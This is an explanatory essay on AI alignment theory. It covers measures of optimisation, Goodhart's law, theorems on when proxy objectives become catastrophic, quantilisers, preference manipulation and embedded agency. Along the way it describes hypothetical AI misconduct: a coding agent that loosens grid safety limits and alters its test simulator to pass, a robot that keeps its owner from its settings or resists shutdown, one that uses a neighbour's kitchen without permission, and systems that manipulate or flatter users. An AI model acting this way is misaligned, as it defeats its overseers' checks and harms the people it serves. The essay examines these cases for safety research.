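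The same discussion imagines two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but the first scores far more bits because the measure is based on results rather than effort. This may suit questions of safety, since Maria has more reason to care what the robot brings about than how hard it worked.

The baseline must also leave out the optimiser's influence. If you ask what will happen on the drive, you expect to reach the airport whichever way your friend turns. You have to imagine the friend turning at random while everything else stays the same. A commenter on *Optimisation Measures* (2023) quotes a point from the essay *Meaning and Agency*, that you must know where an agent is before you can selectively forget it. The measure can therefore check a guess about where an agent is, but it is a poor way to find one.

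### More bits can mean a worse dinner

Yudkowsky's measure uses the order of the outcomes and ignores how much better one is than another. Suppose burnt toast, soup and stew are equally likely by default, and Maria rates them 0, 3 and 4. One robot always serves soup, which scores log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits. Another serves stew half the time and burnt toast otherwise. It scores 1.58 bits for stew and none for toast, or 0.79 on average. But Maria's average utility is only 2 with the second robot, compared with 3 with the first. Maximising expected utility is therefore different from maximising bits, because it favours the first robot over the second.

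Including utilities in the measure is difficult. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers one version in which adding a terrible outcome that could never happen pushes the score towards zero. In another, based on work by Wentworth, each extra unit of expected utility counts as one extra bit, so doubling every utility doubles the bits even though Maria's preferences haven't changed.

*Optimisation Measures* sets out six requirements for a measure of optimisation, including that rescaling the utilities makes no difference and that the score rises whenever expected utility does. It proves that any measure meeting all six is expected utility with a particular zero and unit. Scott Garrabrant's alternative drops one requirement and measures the smallest disturbance to the baseline that would achieve a result at least as good. If dinner can only be on time or late, raising the chance that it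 is on time from 50 to 90 per cent scores 0.74 bits, and making it certain scores an infinite number of bits.

### The bottle cap and the Go master

A simpler idea is that a system optimises something if there is more of that thing than there would be without the system. Daniel Filan gives a counterexample in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018). Water stays in a bottle much more reliably with the cap on, but the cap is only a rigid object that somebody designed for this purpose.

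Yudkowsky can deny that the bottle cap is an optimiser because its shape explains the result more simply than a goal would. Filan is uneasy about this reply, since a program that searches badly, in complicated ways that we can predict from its code, should still count as an optimiser. So he adds a second example, his liver, which is hard to describe and without which he would earn nothing. It is hard to think of anything else the liver could do that would make him richer, but it isn't optimising his bank balance.

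Filan later described a case that goes wrong in the opposite direction, in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. He imagines choosing his moves carefully in a game of Go, unaware that the champion Shin Jinseo is standing behind him, ready to take over if he plays badly or disappears. Removing Filan would improve his side's chances, but he is still optimising to win. A commenter replied that if he only wanted his side to win, not handing over to the champion would be a failure to optimise. But Filan doesn't know the champion is there, so judging him fairly requires knowing how he sees the situation.

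Filan wants a definition based on a system's internal workings, so that someone could identify an optimiser from its code before running it. In a later review of his post, he said he knew of none. *Defining optimization* notes that even with an exact definition, people might be unable to tell in practice whether a given system meets it.

### Recovering from disturbance

*The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system by how it behaves over time. Such a system moves towards a small set of target states from a much larger set of starting states, called the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way.

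Flint illustrates this with a program that finds the square root of 2 by minimising (x² − 2)². It starts at x = 1, where the slope is −4, so with a step size of 0.001 it moves to 1.004. It repeats this until it reaches about 1.414. If someone changes x to 3 while the program is running, it still ends up at 1.414. If they change it to −1, it goes to −1.414 instead, so −1 lies outside the basin for the positive root.

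The bottle cap fails this test because the target states, with the water inside the bottle, are the same as the starting states, and a drop that gets out doesn't come back. A ball in a valley passes because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes. If we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the system also recovers when someone builds a barrier across the slope. Flint treats optimisation as a matter of degree, and the system with the robot has more of it.

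Flint treats the system as a whole, without dividing it into an optimiser and the thing it optimises. A tree regrows after someone cuts it down, but no part of the tree optimises the rest. For Flint, asking whether Filan's liver is the optimiser is like asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. The definition needs no preference order, but someone must choose the system, the target states and the disturbances that count. They also need a way to compare the sizes of the two sets, or "small" has no meaning.

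Flint's definition includes systems that the proposal isn't about, such as a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley. He also describes a narrower property, retargetability, which a system has if a tiny change can give it a different target. Altering a few memory cells could make the robot push the ball uphill, but no change that small would redirect a ball with no robot pushing it. Premise 4 assumes that the robot is retargetable and that its designers can find the right change.

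### Selection and control

Abram Demski argues in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that "optimisation" covers two kinds of process. A selection process tries many candidates, gets feedback on each and keeps the best. Only the final choice matters. A control system, such as a guided missile, follows a single path, and each decision affects which choices it has later.

Yudkowsky's measure works well for selection, because the candidates and their scores are available to compare. A controller produces only one result, so to score that result we have to imagine what else could have happened and often infer what the controller was aiming for. We also have to separate the controller from its surroundings, which Flint's definition doesn't require.

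Selection and control often occur together. A chess program has to control a single game, but it chooses each move by searching through many possible ones. Evolution also produces good controllers, such as animals, by selection. But control doesn't require search. A thermostat can warm a cold room by leaving the heater on until the room is warm enough, without comparing different heating schedules.

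*Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021) makes a related distinction with the example of choosing a rock by weight. A person can compare the rocks directly on a balance, or weigh each one and search a spreadsheet of the results. The second method adds sources of error, such as a drifting scale or a search result matched to the wrong rock.

In the proposal, "maximise" refers to selection among possible plans inside the robot's model of the world. But Premise 5 is about control, since Maria cares how the evening actually goes. If the robot compares 1,024 plans, weighted equally, and picks the one it rates highest, it has made a 10-bit selection. If it is wrong about when the fish will arrive, that plan could still lead to the worst possible dinner, which scores 0 bits as an outcome.

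A stricter definition is associated with Evan Hubinger, whom the podcast AXRP (2021) interviewed about trained models that themselves optimise. This definition requires an optimiser to search internally for options that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Demski objects that this excludes some powerful controllers, such as plants, which achieve complicated goals without such a search.

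### The definitions applied to four systems

The table applies three of these accounts to the same systems. Flint discusses the ball and a network that recognises faces, and Demski discusses evolution and the thermostat. The other entries follow from their definitions and Yudkowsky's.

| System | Does it score bits? | Is it an optimising system in Flint's sense? | Is it selection or control? |
|---|---|---|---|
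| Ball rolling into a valley | Yes, if lower is better, though "it rolls downhill" explains as much | Yes, but a weak one | Neither |
| Evolution | Many, if having more descendants is better | Often, for traits that suit a stable environment | Selection |
| Thermostat | A few, for room temperature, though its rule explains as much | Yes, together with the heater and the room | Control |
| Trained network | It depends on the task and the baseline | Not if it only recognises faces, but possibly if it acts and sees the results | Training is selection, while the network may act as a controller |

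The trained network is the hardest case because its training and its use are separate processes. The training program optimises, since it repeatedly adjusts the network to improve a score, but the finished network may not search for anything.

### What good performance reveals about the inside

Recent theorems show that good enough behaviour requires some internal structure. Richens and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, its policy can be used to recover a model of its environment. Their method starts from a known goal and infers the model, unlike inverse reinforcement learning. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to settings with chance and hidden information.

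Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, derives a similar result from bets. Suppose Maria's hob lights on 70 per cent of presses. The robot must press it ten times, after first committing to either "it will light at most k times" or "it will light more than k times". It succeeds only if it chose correctly. Its regret is the fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible:

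regret = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

Here w is the probability that the robot picks the worse bet, and m is the better bet's chance of winning minus one half. If the better bet wins 90 per cent of the time, m is 0.4, and a robot with a regret of 5 per cent picks the worse bet about 5.6 per cent of the time.

An observer can now vary k and see where the robot switches. A perfect bettor chooses "more than k" for every k from 0 to 6 and "at most k" from 7 upwards. Nayebi's formula subtracts a half from the number of "more than" choices and divides by the number of presses, giving (7 − 0.5) / 10 = 0.65. With 100 presses it gives 0.695, close to the true 0.7. With a single press it gives 0.5 for any hob that lights more often than not. An accurate model is therefore necessary for doing well at long tasks but not at short ones.

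Nayebi's theorem requires only low average regret, and it allows the agent to choose partly at random. The version that recovers these probabilities assumes the agent can see the full state of a finite world with fixed rules and can get from any state to any other. If some of the state is hidden, different hidden causes can look the same, so the probabilities may be impossible to recover, but the agent must still remember whatever it needs to tell apart situations that call for different bets.

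This partly achieves what Filan wanted, because it connects behaviour to something inside the system. But it shows only that the robot has information about the hob. That doesn't prove the robot searches through plans, because an enormous table listing the right choice for every goal would contain the same information. The theorem also assumes that someone gives the agent each goal, so it can't show that the agent has one of its own.

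### Which results depend on the definition

Many results about maximisers don't require a measure of optimisation. The robot that never stops preparing for a feast and the robot that keeps Maria away from its settings would each rank their policies the same way whatever baseline we used to count bits. These results hold whether the robot finds its policy by searching or has it built in, as long as the policy is available and the robot follows it.

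Claims that stronger optimisation makes an error worse need a measure of optimisation, because they compare a robot that optimises a little with one that optimises a lot. The measure depends on the baseline, and the stew scored 10 bits, 2 bits or 1 bit with different baselines. A quantiliser's design includes a baseline set of actions, and the quantiliser chooses at random from the best few per cent of them.

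When we apply either kind of result to a real robot, its internal workings matter. Suppose two robots cook equally good dinners, one from habit and the other by searching for plans. Maria couldn't tell from months of good dinners which one she had. But if the hob breaks, the first may keep pressing the button while the second goes next door and uses the neighbour's kitchen without asking.

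## Maximising a value function that is almost right

Premise 5 depends on what happens when a powerful system maximises a proxy that is slightly wrong. Yudkowsky thinks the result would usually be terrible, because human value is fragile. In a passage that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky argues that a future shaped by goals that don't inherit human morality in detail "will contain almost nothing of worth".

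Each of Yudkowsky's main examples removes one thing people care about from an AI's values. A system whose values left out boredom might find the single best experience and replay it forever. If they left out contact with reality, it might put everyone into machines that simulate happy lives. If they left out consciousness, it might create a flourishing civilisation in which nobody feels anything. He also suggests that smaller errors would do similar damage. He expects that if someone began to alter an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness, the value created by an AI following it would fall rapidly.

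The usual explanation is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four versions, all of which could spoil Maria's dinner:

- Regressional: the recipe with the highest rating probably owes some of its rating to luck, so choosing by ratings also selects for errors in them.
- Extremal: more salt improves the soup within the range Maria has tried, but not far beyond it.
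- Causal: Maria's father eats more when he is well, but bigger portions won't cure him.
- Adversarial: a fishmonger who learns that the robot buys the fish with the brightest eyes can brighten the eyes of old fish.

Carlsmith thinks the extremal version of the argument for fragility is the strongest. A proxy may track real value well among familiar outcomes, but a powerful optimiser searches a far larger space, where the two may no longer be correlated. The outcome with the highest proxy score might then be no better for people than a random arrangement of matter. Several researchers have tried to work out exactly when this happens.

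### Leaving something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies proxies that omit some of what people value. In its model, the world has several attributes and people always want more of each, but the robot's proxy counts only some of them. Because resources are limited, beyond a certain point the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another.

A two-attribute example from a later paper fits Maria's kitchen. Let x be how good dinner tastes and y how peaceful the evening is. Maria values x + y, neither can fall below 0, and the robot can achieve any combination with

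2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Each extra point of taste or peace therefore takes twice as much as the one before. The best evening has about 3.32 points of each, for a total of 6.64.

Suppose an ordinary evening has 3 points of taste and 3 of peace, and the robot's proxy counts only taste. At first the robot uses spare resources to raise taste to 3.58 without disturbing anyone, and Maria's total rises from 6 to 6.58. After that, it can improve dinner only by making the evening less peaceful. It ends with 4.25 points of taste and no peace, so Maria's total falls to 4.25, below the 6 she started with.

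Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the robot could give up a little of it to get more of an attribute it counts. A second theorem shows that the damage has no limit if, roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or very bad, and an omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the kitchen, taste can never exceed 4.32, however much peace the robot sacrifices. If peace could fall to −10, Maria's total would be about −5.7.

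They also simulated a content recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Whichever two attributes the proxy included, total value eventually fell below its starting level.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth objects that this model covers only one kind of proxy. A proxy could also count everything that matters but weigh it wrongly, or measure something that merely tends to accompany what people want. Neth's main objection is to the condition in the second theorem. In one way it is too weak, because it doesn't imply that the proxy ever does harm. If Maria's evenings had started with 2 points of each attribute, the robot's focus on taste would have raised her total from 4 to 4.25, because there was a limit on how far peace could fall.

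In another way the condition is too strong, because it excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. We could squeeze Maria's totals between 0 and 1 without changing their order. The robot would do the same things and she would rank the results the same way, but the condition would no longer hold.

Neth proposes a replacement condition, Actual Balance, which holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than today. Together with the first theorem, it implies that maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they were. Actual Balance holds when Maria starts with 3 of each, because no evening without peace can score more than 4.25, but not when she starts with 2 of each. The condition comes close to assuming the conclusion. Its advantage is that people can judge whether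 it is true of their own lives without knowing their utility functions. Neth also notes that these results concern the long run and don't show how soon the harm begins.

### One wrong number

A proxy can also be catastrophic even when it leaves nothing out. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) imagine developers who train an agent until its value function passes a test of similarity to human values, then let it optimise the world. They ask which tests would rule out every disastrous value function.

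They define an optimiser by its effect on probabilities. It takes a value function, a starting distribution over states of the world and a number k, its optimising power, and returns a new distribution. When k is 0, the distribution stays the same. As k increases, the average score under the value function never falls, and in the limit all the probability moves to states with scores arbitrarily close to the highest. (For functions without upper and lower limits, the definition separately requires the average score to approach its highest possible value.)

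A proxy is catastrophic if, for every optimiser and every starting distribution, average human value falls to its lowest possible level as k grows. It is η-catastrophic if we know only that this average ends at or below some level η.

In the simplest version, the world has finitely many states, with values between 0 and 1, and the test limits the fraction of states on which the agent and the humans disagree. If the humans give no state a score of 1 and don't rate all states the same, a catastrophic proxy can pass any test that permits even one error, because it can give the worst state a score of 1 and agree with the humans on every other state.

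Cross and colleagues illustrate this with a railway junction where two trains are approaching and an agent controls two switches. The humans prefer both trains to go straight, since unnecessary turns cause delays. If both trains turn, they crash.

| Setting | Human value | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
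| Both trains turn and crash | 0 | 1.0 |

One optimiser that fits the definition is the Boltzmann optimiser, which uses the same exponential formula as the earlier model of Maria's noisy choices:

P(state) ∝ starting probability × e^(k × proxy score)

If all four settings start out equally likely, average human value is 0.50 at k = 0. It falls to 0.49 at k = 1 and 0.26 at k = 10, where the chance of a crash is about 70 per cent, and approaches 0 as k grows further. If the one wrong number were corrected, the same optimiser would achieve 0.87 at k = 10.

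A junction with four settings is easy to check completely, but 20 switches have more than a million settings. If one setting had the wrong score, testing 10,000 at random would find it less than 1 per cent of the time.

The humans are safer if they regard many states as perfect, because a catastrophic proxy must score all of those wrongly as well. If 100 of 1,000 states are perfect and the humans use at least three different scores, a catastrophic proxy must make at least 101 errors.

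This protection disappears when the world varies continuously. Here the value functions are continuous, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1, and the test limits the probability that the proxy is wrong by more than a chosen margin. Cross and colleagues prove that for every test of this kind, however strict, some catastrophic proxy passes. They construct it by adding a thin spike to the true function at its lowest point, so that the worst state scores highest. If the test samples states from a continuous distribution, it will almost certainly miss a thin enough spike.

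All these proxies are close to human values in most places and badly wrong somewhere. A proxy that is never more than slightly wrong is much less dangerous. Suppose its score for every state is within ε of the true value. The proxy can overrate the state the agent picks by at most ε and underrate the best state by at most ε, so an agent that maximises the proxy loses at most 2ε of true value. If the railway proxy had never been off by more than 0.05, the agent could have lost at most 0.1.

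For an agent that acts repeatedly, the error has to be small compared with what the agent can gain by acting well. The robot that prepared forever had an error of 6 points a day, far more than it could have earned by holding feasts.

### Caring about everything in the wrong proportions

Cross and colleagues also consider the kind of proxy that Neth thought was missing, one that depends on all the attributes people care about and increases with each. Its only fault is that it trades them off at the wrong rates. For example, a restaurant's AI might have a proxy that increases with both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction, but give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

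Their theorem concerns the outcomes in which no attribute can improve without another getting worse, which economists call the Pareto frontier. The frontier here includes outcomes that the system can approach but never reach. Provided the attributes can't grow or shrink without limit, an η-catastrophic proxy of this kind exists if and only if some outcome on the frontier has a human value of η or less. In Maria's kitchen, the worst evening on the frontier scores 4.25 and has either no peace or no taste. Some proxy that values both will lead the robot to choose such an evening. But no such proxy can lead it to the worst evening of all, which has neither peace nor taste, because the robot could score higher on the proxy by improving both.

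The harm depends on how wrong the proxy's proportions are. If the proxy counts taste twice as heavily as peace, the robot chooses about 3.74 of taste and 2.74 of peace. Maria gets 6.47 instead of 6.64, a difference she would barely notice. The robot gives up peace completely only if the proxy weights taste at least 19 times as heavily. A differently shaped frontier could make the loss larger, but a fully catastrophic result requires an outcome that is neither better nor worse than any other on every attribute at once. Cross and colleagues call this possible but not very natural.

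Learning everything Maria cares about therefore protects her, even if the robot gets the weights somewhat wrong. But it doesn't solve the thin spike problem, which arises when the robot misjudges a particular state.

### How much information a safe objective needs

These theorems show that dangerous proxies exist. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much designers would have to tell a very capable agent about their values to avoid disaster. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, not how the agent brings them about.

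They define catastrophe by comparing two robots. A robot whose neural network has random settings will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen reward function is much more dangerous, because it will competently rearrange the world in pursuit of an arbitrary goal. An average result is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set somewhere between these two robots' results.

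One example is a coding agent that manages an energy grid and earns reward for preventing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The designers could forbid either trick once they thought of it, but there may be too many tricks to list in advance.

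The designers must specify the objective before they know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. To stay above the threshold, the objective must contain at least this many bits of information about their true values:

bits ≥ (1 / a) × [t × log₂(t / b) + (1 − t) × log₂((1 − t) / (1 − b))]

Here t is the threshold, on a scale where the best outcome scores 1. The baseline b is roughly what an agent achieves by maximising an arbitrary reward function. The attainability a is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried.

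With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.001, the part in square brackets is about 4 bits. If attainability is one in a million, the objective needs about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, roughly the text of a novel. At one in a trillion, it needs half a terabyte, or about a million novels. The baseline matters much less, since making it a thousand times smaller only slightly more than doubles the number of bits needed.

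To see why attainability matters so much, suppose the designers rate complete evenings, down to the last detail, and each evening has a one in a million chance of being possible on the night. The designers don't know which ones will be possible, so they have to rate about a million before they can expect to have rated one that the robot can bring about.

The proof assumes that the value of one outcome provides no information about the value of any other. A robot that learns Maria likes soup at seven therefore learns nothing about whether she would like the same soup a minute later. This is very unrealistic for human values, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge it as a limitation.

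In their second theorem, outcomes fall into groups. All outcomes in a group have the same value, but knowing one group's value still gives no information about another's. The formula stays the same, except that a is now the chance of reaching any outcome in the group. They argue that grouping may not help much because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together, as when the fish doesn't arrive and no version of the stew can be made.

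That is plausible for stew but not for everything Maria values. The robot may have many unrelated ways to keep her father free from pain, so the failure of one needn't rule out the others. Suppose a group contains a thousand outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being possible. The chance that at least one is possible is about one in a thousand, and the requirement falls from 4 million bits to about 4,000. The bound is therefore most worrying if an outcome's value depends on details that the robot can't infer from other cases, and much less worrying if a few broad features determine that value.

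### Whether dangerous proxies are likely

Cross and colleagues note that proving a catastrophic proxy exists doesn't show that training is likely to produce one. They call their own thin spike unnatural and expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to serve people well. Calculating the probability of a catastrophic proxy would require knowing how likely training is to produce each value function. Neural networks seem to favour simple functions, but what counts as simple depends on the language used to describe the functions, as it did for Armstrong and Mindermann.

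Even if errors are rare, the robot is more likely to act on one the more options it considers. Suppose its proxy greatly overrates one plan in a million. If the robot compares ten plans for dinner, it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding one of these overrated plans. If it compares ten million, it will almost certainly find one and prefer it to all the good plans. A proxy's error rate in ordinary use is therefore a poor guide to how often a maximiser will choose badly. This calculation assumes that errors are scattered at random and that the plans are available to the robot, which may not be true.

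Carlsmith says the general argument for fragility isn't airtight, because someone still has to explain when and why a proxy stops tracking real value. He also cites Katja Grace, who observes that Yudkowsky's examples are rather special cases of being "slightly different". One of them, removing all concern for consciousness, is a larger change than the phrase suggests.

The argument may also prove too much. It sets no lower limit on how small a difference in values can lead to disaster, so it seems to apply to differences between people. Utilitarians who want as much happiness as possible and those who only want to prevent suffering agree about most everyday questions, but the first group might fill the universe with bliss, while the second might prefer it empty. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept a life inside an experience machine, which is one of Yudkowsky's examples of a disaster.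 If we fully accepted the argument, we would each have to fear being ruled by anyone else, or even by ourselves after a moving book had slightly changed our values.

Carlsmith thinks many people would create a future far better than one full of paperclips, the field's standard example of a worthless goal. If he is right, some differences in values are harmless even under extreme optimisation, and we need to know which ones. Part of the answer may be that giving one value too much weight does less harm than leaving another out. In the kitchen example, the robot did well when it weighed taste too heavily and badly when it ignored peace. But people resemble one another in many ways that an AI may not resemble them, so even if one person's values would lead to a future that others find good, that is weak evidence that an AI's proxy would.

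### Optimising less

If a proxy becomes dangerous only under strong optimisation, developers could limit how strongly the system optimises it. The table uses the railway example to show when this works, giving the average human value for the same faulty proxy with two starting distributions. In the first, all four settings are equally likely. In the second, the crash setting has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the other three are equally likely, as they might be if the agent started from the habits of ordinary signallers.

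| Optimising power k | All settings equally likely | Crash starts at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Moderate optimisation is very useful with the safer start, because it favours sending both trains straight long before it makes the crash likely. But even slight optimisation does harm with the uniform start.

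Marklund and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Their agent maximises

λ × expected proxy reward − distance from the starting policy

where λ is the optimisation pressure and the distance measures how far the agent's choices depart from the best it could do while knowing nothing about its surroundings or the designers' values. However little information the designers can provide, some proxy and some amount of pressure improve on that starting point. The theorem assumes finitely many policies and outcomes, and that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out. It doesn't imply that every proxy has a safe and useful level of pressure, and the first column of the table shows one that doesn't.

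Developers already do something similar when they keep a language model close to its original version during reinforcement learning, or stop the training early. Neth cites experiments by Gao and others in which real performance rose and then fell as a system optimised a simplified reward model. It is hard to know when to stop, because the proxy's score keeps rising after the real value has begun to fall.

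A person could watch for the turning point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the robot can reach the best possible outcome if someone keeps changing its proxy to count the attributes that currently matter most and least for the resources they use, while it holds all the others constant. Neth replies that this requires measuring every attribute and how much it matters, and people use proxies because they can't do that. More modestly, he suggests stopping the robot when things start getting worse and trying a different proxy. Maria could have stopped hers at a total of 6.58, close to the best possible. But this works only if the decline is gradual, unlike a train crash, she notices it, and the robot lets her switch it off.

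The quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits optimisation without relying on someone to notice the harm. It starts with a baseline distribution of actions, such as those a careful cook might take, and uses the proxy to rank them. It then picks at random from the best few per cent, in proportion to their baseline probabilities.

Choosing from the top 1 per cent makes any action at most 100 times as likely as it is under the baseline, so the quantiliser's expected harm is at most 100 times the baseline's, however wrong the proxy is. In general, choosing from the top fraction q multiplies expected harm by at most 1/q. On the railway with the safer start, a quantiliser that chooses from the top 10 per cent crashes the trains 1 per cent of the time and achieves an average human value of 0.89. With the top 1 per cent, the trains crash 10 per cent of the time and the average is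 0.81, and with the top 0.1 per cent they always crash.

This guarantee depends on how safe the baseline is. If the baseline makes all four railway settings equally likely, the top quarter contains only the setting that causes the crash. Designers would need a baseline distribution of actions that is already very safe, and they might have to learn it from people, whose worst actions are rare but can be terrible. The baseline might also include handing the task to another machine without this limit, and a quantiliser could rank that action highly.

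The bound also applies to each choice separately. Suppose the careful cook has a one in a million chance of burning the house down on any evening. In the worst case, the quantiliser raises this to 1 in 10,000. Over ten years of dinners, the cook's risk is about 0.4 per cent and the quantiliser's is about 31 per cent. Quantilising a ten-year plan as a whole would avoid this, but it requires a baseline for complete plans, and very good plans may be extremely rare in that baseline.

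Even for a single choice, the limit on harm also limits what the robot can achieve. If the cook would think of some brilliant plan once in a billion evenings, the quantiliser will choose it at most once in ten million. Much of the proposal's appeal was that a machine might serve people's values in ways they would never think of themselves, and a quantiliser is very unlikely to choose those ways.

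## Boundaries between a person, the world and the system

A robot that maximises how well Maria's life satisfies her values can do so by changing either her life or her values. The robot whose goal was to satisfy whatever she valued when she sat down to eat stood to gain by persuading her to love soup. Even if it had known her values perfectly at every moment, it could still have preferred to change them.

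The robot's designers can't solve this by forbidding it to influence Maria, because almost any help influences her. When the robot tells her that the doctor has moved her father's dose to nine o'clock, she stops wanting dinner at seven. The designers have to separate acceptable influence from manipulation, which requires some idea of the boundary between Maria and the rest of the world.

### Preferences that an AI can change

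Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the usual model of reinforcement learning to people whose preferences change. Their model has five parts:

- states of the world, s
- cognitive states of the person, θ, which cover anything that affects her judgements, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions
- actions the AI can take, a
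- a transition function, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of each next state of the world and of the person
- a reward function, R_θ, for each cognitive state.

A person in one cognitive state can also score what happens while she is in another. For example, when Maria is sober, she can have firm views about what the robot should let her do when she is drunk. The AI influences her if her cognitive states are likely to develop differently than if it did nothing, whether or not it was trying to change them.

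In the paper's main example, an AI decides each day whether to show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. If it does, he is a conspiracy theorist the next day. If it does nothing, he returns to his natural state. He scores the two actions as follows:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob never wants to see the theories, even if he were to become a believer, while influenced Bob always wants to see them. No policy is best by both sets of scores, so the designers have to decide which Bob's scores count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding, and the table shows them applied to three days that start with natural Bob.

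| Whose scores count | Never showing them | Showing them every day | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time: Bob as he is that day | 30 | 100 | Shows them |
| Final: Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 | Shows them |
| Initial: Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 | Nothing |
| Natural shifts: Bob as he would have been without the AI | 30 | −300 | Nothing |
| Constrained: real-time, with influence forbidden | 30 | Not allowed | Nothing |
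| Myopic: real-time, but looking only one day ahead | 10 | −100 | Nothing |
| Privileged: one Bob, chosen by the designers | 30 or −300 | −300 or 300 | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD: every possible Bob, each with a veto | 30 and −300 | −300 and 300 | Nothing |

Under the real-time standard, the first day of influence scores −100 and each later day scores 100. Over two days the AI would get 0 for influencing Bob and 20 for leaving him alone, so influence gives the higher total only if the AI plans at least three days ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for irreversible influence. If the person's average score afterwards, by their new preferences, is higher than the best they could have had by their old ones, an AI that plans far enough ahead will choose to influence them. Under the final standard, planning even one day ahead is enough.

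Recommender systems that learn from clicks already come close to the real-time standard, because people click on what they prefer at that moment. Training language models on people's judgements of finished answers comes close to the final standard, which may help explain why these models flatter their users.

### Why the cautious standards fail too

Most of the other standards protect natural Bob but fail in other cases. If Bob had started as a conspiracy theorist, the initial standard would keep him one, and would push him back if he recovered. The initial standard can also drive people away from the preferences it serves. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. By the initial standard, an AI should encourage him for ever, although he would score each day as a poet at −10.

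The natural-shifts standard gives the same result, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the AI. The final standard gives an odder result, in which the AI encourages him until the last day and then stops, so that his old ambition returns in time for him to approve of all the days he hated.

Looking only one day ahead doesn't reliably prevent harmful influence either. A reader may enjoy clickbait today and lose trust in the whole service tomorrow. A myopic system serves the clickbait, while one that plans further ahead can take the lost trust into account, which protects this reader even though the same planning endangers Bob.

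Forbidding influence altogether leaves the AI doing nothing in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, and would make a tutor or a therapy chatbot pointless. Their ParetoUD is less strict. It permits influence if every version of the person the AI could bring about would find the AI's policy at least as good as inaction. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. Any version, however strange, can veto a policy, so inaction is often the only one left.

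Carroll and colleagues use a second story to argue that a better formula wouldn't solve the problem. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana doesn't want nudges, while energised Diana wants them even for times when she is tired. The scores and transitions are the same as Bob's, yet many people who side with natural Bob would side with energised Diana. Any rule based only on these numbers must treat both cases alike, so it will be wrong about one of them.

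A critic could object that the model leaves out something relevant, such as whether the AI misled Bob. That is probably right, but this information is what distinguishes manipulation from influence, and the designers were hoping to get that distinction from the model. Carroll and colleagues prove that the designers can always include it in one fixed reward function over whole histories once someone has decided which changes to approve.

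The real-time standard assumes that natural Bob and influenced Bob measure their points in the same unit. It also gives each Bob a reason to exaggerate. Natural Bob could make his −100 more negative until influencing him was no longer worthwhile, and influenced Bob could then raise his 100 in response. Both problems weaken a defence that another critic might offer, that if influenced Bob really gets 100 points a day, perhaps the AI should influence him.

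Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. This is encouraging for a robot that aims to help Maria in ordinary ways, but less so for one that maximises, because it must also decide which of the acceptable changes to prefer.

### A system inside the world it models

The boundary between the robot and the world also poses a problem. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two agents. Alexei is playing a video game. He observes it only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, he can model the whole game, and nothing in the game can alter his brain. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. It is too big for her to model completely, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything else in it, so the world can change how she thinks.

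Most theories of rational action describe Alexei, including AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal reinforcement learner. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its observations, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. But AIXI itself isn't computable, so no environment it considers could contain it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) proves that failures commonly attributed to AIXI as a model of agents like Emmy do occur. The paper focuses on a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its observations.

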